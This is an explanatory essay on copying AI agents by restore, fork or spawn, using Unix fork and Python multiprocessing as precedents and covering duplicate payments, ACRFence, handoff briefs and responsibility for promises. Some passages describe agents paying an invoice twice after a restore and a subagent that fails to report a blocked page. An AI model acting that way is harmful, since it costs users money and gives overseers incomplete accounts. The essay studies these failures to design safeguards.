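HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and access keys for other software, had a comparable bug. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 report that a single-use token reappeared in Vault's database after somebody restored it from a snapshot. A server-side record of used tokens therefore stops a restored agent from reusing a token, but not if the server itself is restored from a snapshot taken before the token was used.

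### Execution continuity

These restores break what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity. This property requires the approvals, test results, assumptions and completed actions that remain after a restore to fit together as they could have in one uninterrupted run.

A restore can immediately make an agent's context inconsistent with its files by combining versions that never existed together. Suppose an agent fixes a security flaw in a file, runs the tests and notes in its context that they passed. If somebody then restores only the file to the version from before the fix, the agent may rely on that note and submit the flawed version without testing it again.

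A restored state can be consistent and still lead to an action that shouldn't happen. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues with a LangGraph workflow, a user approved an invoice, and the next step was to make the payment and fetch the receipt. LangGraph saves its state only after a step finishes. The payment went through but fetching the receipt failed, so the latest checkpoint still recorded the invoice as approved and unpaid, as it had been before the step began. The workflow resumed from that checkpoint and paid a second time under the same approval.

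The workflow had no stable idempotency key, so this duplicate payment could happen without a model inventing a new reference. If the payment and the receipt had been separate steps, a failed receipt would not have caused a second payment. But the workflow could still have crashed between making the payment and recording it.

In the 1,735 runs, Wu and colleagues found 40 cases (2.3%) in which a restore erased the agent's record of an outside action without undoing the action. There were 17 in LangGraph, 11 in Hermes, 7 in CrewAI, 4 in Cline and 1 in E2B. Their manual check suggests that the automatic method missed about one such case in ten, so the true number was probably around 44.

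The rate is low mainly because most of the benchmark tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments, and few made lasting changes to outside services. An agent that mainly pays invoices would have far more opportunities to carry out an action twice. Wu and colleagues found no mismatches among the agent's own parts in the runs with E2B, which has the widest recovery boundary of the five, but they still found the one unrecorded outside action.

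### Two running agents with one instruction

Zheng et al. and Wu et al. tested restores, but neither tested a fork that leaves two agents running with the same unfinished instruction. Applying their results to forks is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

Suppose a user has told an agent, "Pay Bob $500 once you've checked his invoice." A developer forks the agent while it is checking, and both copies continue. Each finds that the invoice is correct, so each has a good reason to pay. Like the "start" line in the buffer, the instruction was waiting when the fork happened, and both copies will act on it.

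The two agents will probably make the same decision about whether to pay, but they are much less likely to generate the same reference. A UUID has 32 digits and letters. Even if the agents had a 90% chance of choosing the same character at each step, they would produce the same UUID less than 4% of the time. So both agents would probably make the payment, and the bank could not recognise the second as a repeat.

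Forked agents can make a duplicate payment even if nothing has crashed and neither agent has lost any information. After a restore, the first payment has normally already been made, so an agent that checks the account's recent payments can find it. But two forked agents' requests may reach the bank at nearly the same time, so both agents might check, find nothing, and then pay.

In other ways a fork is easier to manage, because the developer or the framework chooses when it happens. The framework could let the agent finish the payment first, the equivalent of flushing the buffer. That isn't always an option, because the agent shouldn't pay Bob just to make forking easier. The framework could also assign the instruction to one copy and tell the other not to carry it out. Wang and Zheng's rule that only the first branch to commit succeeds would help too, but only if the system held both payments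 until a branch committed.

Another possibility is to choose the payment reference before the fork and store it with the instruction. If both agents then try to pay, they send the same reference and the bank makes only one payment. The tool that sends the request should add the reference, because a model may miscopy a long identifier from its context.

### Replaying the result or declaring a new branch

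Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a system that would sit between an agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare the purpose of each new tool call with the logged actions, ignoring details that normally change between attempts, such as reference numbers and times.

If the agent tried to pay Bob $500 again, ACRFence would return the recorded receipt without contacting the bank. If the agent tried to pay Carol instead, ACRFence would block the call, show the agent the earlier payment, and require it to declare a new branch before going ahead. ACRFence would also warn the agent before it made a call with an approval that had already been used.

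Zheng and colleagues hadn't built this system when they published the paper, so there are no results on how well it works. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deceived.

Returning the recorded receipt is a sensible way to handle the $500 example. It prevents the second payment and puts the missing information back into the agent's context. It doesn't depend on the bank's duplicate check, and developers wouldn't have to describe every tool in advance.

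The comparison is harder when two similar actions are both intended. Suppose the agent pays Bob $500 for October, crashes, and is restored to a checkpoint from before the payment. The user then asks it to pay Bob $500 for November too. The agent should get the old receipt for October and make a new payment for November. If the comparing model treated both payments as repeats, Bob would be $500 short even though the agent had a receipt for each month. To prevent this, ACRFence would at least have to count how many times it had returned each logged result.

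The log also has the output commit problem. If ACRFence crashed after the bank paid but before logging the payment, it would have nothing to compare the next request with. It could reduce this danger by logging each request and its reference before sending it. After a crash, it could then send the same reference again, and the bank would recognise it. ACRFence would work best as an addition to idempotency keys stored where a restore doesn't affect them.

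Declaring a branch is useful because people often restore an agent so that it can do something different. If the agent should have paid Carol, the new branch lets it pay her, but somebody still has to decide whether to ask Bob for the $500 back.

ACRFence is incomplete for two agents running at once. It compares a new call with one already in the log, but when two forked agents act at the same moment, there may be no entry yet. ACRFence would have to reserve the action for whichever agent requested it first and make the other wait for the result. It would also need a rule for two declared branches that both inherited the instruction to pay Bob, since both may be trying to pay the same debt.

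A simpler method may be enough for payments with an invoice. The framework could compute the reference from the invoice number, much as Ed25519 computes its secret number from the message. A restored agent and both copies of a forked agent would then get the same reference for the same invoice, and no model would have to judge whether two requests mean the same thing.

This has a drawback with services like Stripe, which also save failed results. If the first attempt ends in a server error, every repeat with the same key returns that error. Once somebody has confirmed that no money moved, the framework needs a new key, which it could make by adding an attempt number to the invoice number. The framework would have to keep this number outside the agent's saved state, or a restore would set it back to one.

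## Fork or spawn, and how far the Unix precedent reaches

Storing an attempt number outside the agent adds another repair, for another kind of state. Baumann and colleagues think Unix programmers shouldn't have to keep making such repairs. They want operating systems to drop fork as a basic call and programmers to spawn new processes instead.

### The case against fork

Their first objection is that a forked child gets nearly everything its parent has by default, so the programmer must remember to remove whatever the child doesn't need. This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which says a program should get only the access its job requires. If a programmer forgets to give a spawned child something it needs, they will probably find out when the child tries to use it.

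Every layer of a system also has to support fork. A library that buffers output or takes locks has to be ready for a fork at any time, even if its author never uses one. The kernel can't duplicate some state, such as the state on a graphics processor, so a program that is computing on one can't safely fork.

Some of the team had learned this from K42, a research operating system built from many separate objects. Its designers wanted any process to be able to fork quickly at any moment, so every type of object that could support a running process needed its own rule for a fork, even if the program using it had no reason to fork. They had planned to offer programs several different interfaces, and they suspect that the complexity of fork made them give up all but two. In hindsight, they would have allowed fork only in single-threaded processes such as shells.

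Speed also favors `posix_spawn`, a standard call that creates a process and starts a new program in it. It took about half a millisecond on the test machine regardless of the parent's size, while fork followed by exec took longer as the parent grew. Chrome has had fork delays of up to 100 milliseconds. Even so, only 41 Ubuntu packages used `posix_spawn`, a small fraction of the number that used fork.

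### What the defenders reply

Ulrich Drepper, who worked on the C library for many years, debated the paper by Baumann and colleagues with Krieger, a co-author. They agreed that fork followed by exec is a bad way to start a new program, since the system makes a copy only to discard it. Drepper complained that the paper confuses this with fork on its own, where the child keeps using what it inherited. Krieger replied that programmers make fewer mistakes when they have to state what they want to share, and that such a basic call shouldn't leave a series of other features undefined. Drepper answered that a system can leave some state undefined after a fork because programmers can adapt to what no longer works.

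Drepper's distinction matters for agents because much of the case against fork concerns a copy that nobody uses, whereas a forked agent uses its inherited context.

Other defenders value the time between fork and exec, when the child can run any code to prepare for the new program. A commenter who signs as nix, in the discussion under LWN's *Microsoft Research* (2019), points out that a spawn call offers only the options its designers thought of. Cross (2019), in *Fork considered harmful*, describes how Akaros, another research system, gets around this by having the parent create a child that doesn't run yet, give it files and settings, and then start it. Baumann and colleagues suggest much the same for cases that `posix_spawn` can't handle. An agent framework can do this easily because it already has to assemble a new agent's context before sending the first request.

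Finch (2019), in *Fork considered harmful*, passes on an observation by Mark Wooding that is harder to answer. Many Unix programs start another program and hand over things they have no information about. One is `nohup`, which makes a command ignore the signal it would get when the user's terminal closes. It changes only that setting and hands over everything else, including open pipes unrelated to `nohup`. If it had to list what to hand over, it would include only what its author had thought of.

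In *Fork considered harmful*, Shah (2019) defends fork by arguing that any change to Unix that complicates it probably went in the wrong direction. He may be right about threads, which Drepper also considers a design flaw, but programs now use them everywhere.

### Python keeps fork but copies less

On Linux, Python's `multiprocessing` module by default started worker processes by forking the main program. Fork hasn't been the default on any platform since version 3.14, according to the Python documentation's *multiprocessing* page.

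The developers' discussion, *Switching default multiprocessing context to "spawn" on POSIX as well*, opens with the deadlocks caused by forking a program with threads. Many users didn't know their programs had threads, because loading NumPy starts some in the background. Their programs froze at random with no explanation. With spawn, a program that isn't ready for the change usually stops with an error, and the most common error message identifies what to fix.

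Spawning is slower, though, and the main program has to convert whatever it sends a worker into a stream of bytes, which is impossible for some Python objects. One participant asked why the new default shouldn't be `forkserver`, which has the same restriction but is faster. With `forkserver`, the program starts a small server process, normally with a single thread, and the server forks whenever the program needs a worker. Each worker is therefore a copy of the nearly empty server and inherits nothing unnecessary from the main program.

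The developers chose `forkserver` for Linux. So Python still forks there by default, but from a process that has very little to inherit.

Python's developers had also tried a warning for programs that relied on the old default, but dropped it as too disruptive, according to the Python documentation's *Pending Removal in Python 3.14*. Some programs can't use the new method. The capturer library, for example, needs to share file descriptors with its worker, so Logan (2025) changed it to request fork explicitly in *Prefer multiprocessing 'fork' start method if available*.

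### A full history or a written brief

A developer who wants a second agent has the same choice. A fork gets the whole conversation, and a spawned agent gets a brief, usually written by the first agent.

The brief can leave out something the new agent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tested models that build AI applications by sending written instructions to a coding subagent. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the main agent failed to pass on information it had, such as the name of a data field. Most of these 29 builds were for compliance reviews, where they scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the other compliance-review builds. Some of that gap may arise because weaker main agents probably write poorer briefs and also make other mistakes.

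*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) explains that even a careful writer's note leaves out observations whose importance the writer hasn't yet recognised. Suppose the agent repairing the shop's delivery dates ignored an odd warning about public holidays. If the next agent sees a second odd warning, it can't connect the two, because the brief doesn't mention the first. The paper recommends storing the full history outside the context, so that whoever writes each new summary can work from it as well as the previous summary.

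Passing a brief through many agents makes the loss worse. Wooding makes a similar point about `nohup`. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a run in which each agent had to copy out the user's instructions for the next. After dozens of delegations the instructions were gone, and the last agent answered a question about a fictional world from its knowledge of the real one. In a different system, where each agent passed on a reference to the stored history, the record was still complete after 69 delegations. If an instruction has a 99% chance of surviving each copy, its chance of surviving 69 copies is about 50%.

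This also weakens the comparison with Python. A Python worker that lacks something it needs usually stops with an error, while a spawned agent that lacks a fact can make a plausible guess and carry on. Python's developers replaced a silent failure with a visible one, but a developer who switches from forked agents to spawned ones may just get a different silent failure.

One weakness of a fork is that its history may contain a conclusion the parent has since rejected. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu (2026) tested children that inherited such a conclusion along with the evidence against it, and found that inheriting the full context made some smaller models do worse.

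A fork is also a poor reviewer because it starts with a copy of the conversation that produced the work. If a user asks Claude Code to check some work, the model may hand the job to a fork. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests naming a particular subagent instead, or blocking forks in the permission settings. But it warns, "Fresh is not the same as independent." A fresh reviewer still reads a brief from the agent whose work it is checking.

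The value of the full history depends on what has happened so far. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents and had a second agent finish each task. The table shows the share of tasks solved when both agents used a Qwen model.

| When the first agent stopped | Runs | Code only | Code and summary notes | Code and full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After its first edit | 75 | 49.3% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
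| After its first test result | 75 | 48.0% | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| After its first edit following a failure | 31 | 35.5% | 45.2% | 48.4% |

Early on, the first agent's full record hardly helped its successors. It helped more after a failure, perhaps because the record, unlike the code, shows what didn't work. Notes gave most of the same benefit. In the last row, successors with the full record solved 15 tasks and those with notes solved 14, a difference too small to rely on. This isn't quite a test of forking, because the successors read the record as someone else's work and the first agent had stopped.

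In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a main agent choose the relevant context for each subagent. With Gemini-3-Flash, their system solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a general test for AI assistants, on the first attempt. OpenHands, the best of the other systems they tested on it, solved 66%. They think choosing the context helps, but the main agent also wrote each subagent's instructions and chose its tools, so this comparison doesn't show how much the choice of context contributed.

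On very long jobs, an agent may lose little by starting fresh. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared an agent that kept its conversation with one whose conversation the researchers cleared every three hours. The cleared agent progressed faster after each restart, and the two usually finished close together. The code, notes and manual were still on disk, so the agent lost only what it hadn't written down.

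Most of a long history is also useful. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) used a model to mark which earlier steps each step depended on, then calculated how many input tokens would be saved if each step received only those. The saving was 8% for the shortest tasks and 33% for the longest, so even in the longest tasks about two thirds of the text had some use.

Some information is lost when a subagent returns its result to the main agent. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives the example of a subagent that can't open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors. Unless the subagent reports the block, the main agent may not learn that the search failed. Forking doesn't prevent this, since the parent of a Claude Code fork also gets only the final result.

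Developers could borrow Python's compromise by preparing an agent that has read the project's code and instructions but hasn't claimed a ticket or promised anything, and forking every worker from it. Each worker would get a short brief and could search the full records of earlier work when something looked odd. In *Fork considered harmful*, Capp (2019) similarly advises Unix programmers to fork early and share exactly what they want to share. Developers would need to check the prepared agent carefully, because every worker would inherit any mistake in it.

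### The argument from Unix, and its premises

Whichever method a developer chooses, the reason to consult Unix at all is an argument by analogy:

1. An agent's state falls into the same four classes as a process's: copied, shared, dropped and made new.
2. The fork bugs came from putting state in the wrong class.
3. Whoever copies an agent can choose the class for each part.

If all three are true, developers can avoid similar bugs by choosing the right class for each part before they copy the agent.

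The first premise is true, but it proves little. A child can get the same thing as its parent, an identical copy, a new one or nothing, and these four options would also apply to the stock of a shop that opens a second branch. It is harder to separate the parts of an agent's state that need different treatment. For example, "I have reserved the room" contains a fact that both agents can use and a responsibility that only one should have. The four options also describe only what the child gets, while some of the parent's state has to change too. If a developer divides a €300 budget between a parent and child, both need a new figure.

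Most of the bugs fit the second premise. Programs copied random-number generator states that should have been new, and shared database connections that each process should have opened for itself. The deadlock fits less well, because copying a mutex and dropping a thread are each defensible and do harm only in combination. LibreSSL's repeated numbers don't fit, because its developers rightly chose to give the child fresh random data, but their code failed to detect the fork. Choosing the right class is therefore necessary but not enough to prevent these bugs.

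The third premise is the weakest, although a framework has more freedom than a Unix programmer in some ways. It can rewrite a context before the new agent starts, whereas a programmer who calls fork can't decide what happens to the state of a library they have never heard of. But existing tools offer only some of the options. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents based on small models, has a setting that gives a subagent either an empty memory or one it shares with its parent, but not a copy of the parent's memory. Whoever copies an agent also has no control over outside services, which may treat two logins as one session. When a model starts a fork on its own, the framework's default settings determine most of these choices.

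### Four objections

One objection is that no kernel lists all of an agent's state. POSIX can give a rule for timers and file locks because the kernel has a record of each one. An agent's state is spread across the developer's machine, the model provider and outside services, and people also remember the promises it made to them. A developer may work through a long checklist, miss something, and have no way to find out.

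This weakens the precedent. But Unix had a complete list only for what the kernel managed. Most of the problems arose in private memory, where the kernel couldn't distinguish a nonce from part of a photograph. An agent's developer is in much the same position as the author of a Unix library, who had to find out how a fork affected data the kernel couldn't interpret. Unix's fork bugs are therefore a better guide to agents than the standard's list of exceptions.

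The precedent is also weaker because nobody can wipe text from an agent's context the way the kernel wipes a page of memory. After a sentence is deleted, the conclusions the agent drew from it remain. The developer has to fork from an earlier point or spawn a new agent, so this objection counts against the third premise but supports the brief.

The other two objections change only the remedy. A forked process resumes at a particular instruction, so a programmer can read the code and work out what both copies will do. A model generates its next action anew, so two forked agents may pay the same bill with different payment references. The framework therefore has to fix the reference in advance or assign the payment to one agent, just as only one process should send it on Unix.

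An agent can also be told about the fork and make new arrangements, which a process can't do unless a programmer has provided for it. For example, the agent might write to a supplier, "Two of us are working on this order. Please send questions about delivery to my colleague." Such arrangements could resolve problems that weren't on any checklist.

Two copies can't easily settle things between themselves, though, because they tend to reason alike. Suppose the framework asks each, separately, whether it will take charge of the order, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing. Then both agree 81% of the time, neither agrees 1% of the time, and exactly one agrees only 18% of the time. Something outside the two agents has to distinguish them. Fork does this for processes through its return value, and a framework could just as easily tell one agent that it keeps the order and the other that it doesn't.

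### Who answers for a promise made before the fork

Unix also keeps some record of each process's identity and parent. After a fork, the child has a new process ID, a link to its parent, and its parent's user ID, which identifies the account whose permissions both processes use. When the child ends, the parent can collect its exit status. In Python, 0 means the child finished normally, 1 usually means an error it didn't handle, and −9 means signal 9 killed it.

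This is enough to manage running processes, but not to reconstruct later what happened. If a program terminates a process, that process's children keep running as orphans. The kernel assigns them another parent, so their parent ID no longer identifies the process that forked them. The kernel also reuses process IDs, so an old log entry for process 2728 may refer to any of several processes.

Agent frameworks can keep better records than Unix because they won't run out of IDs and don't need to delete old entries. EffGen gives each subagent a new ID and stores its parent's ID and its depth, the number of delegations between it and the first agent. A forked agent's record also needs to include the point in the conversation where the agent was copied.

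Suppose an agent tells a caterer at ten o'clock, "We'll confirm the number of guests by Thursday." A developer forks it at half past ten, and at eleven the child asks for a vegan menu. A record of the fork point shows that both agents share the promise about the guests and that only the child requested the menu. Without it, someone who had only the parent's ID would have to compare the two conversations line by line.

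The fork point also helps to trace mistakes. If the child orders 80 meals instead of 60, the cause may be an email that the parent misread before the fork. Reviewing only what the child did after the fork won't reveal that error, so an investigator needs to follow the link back to the parent. They can then check whether the parent and any other copies are relying on the same number.

None of this settles who is responsible for the promise. The user ID is the closest Unix comes to an answer, because both processes still act for the same account after a fork. The caterer made an arrangement with a company and has probably never heard of the fork. It seems right that the company should be responsible for anything its agent promised, whichever copy was supposed to keep the promise. Otherwise a company could escape its commitments by copying an agent and shutting down the original.

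Someone inside the company still has to confirm the number of guests, and an exit status doesn't help with that. The parent agent may finish its assigned job, report success and stop on Wednesday while the caterer is still waiting. A framework could prevent an agent from ending until another agent or a named person had taken over each of its open promises. Unix has no such rule, and the kernel lets a process exit regardless of what its program has promised.
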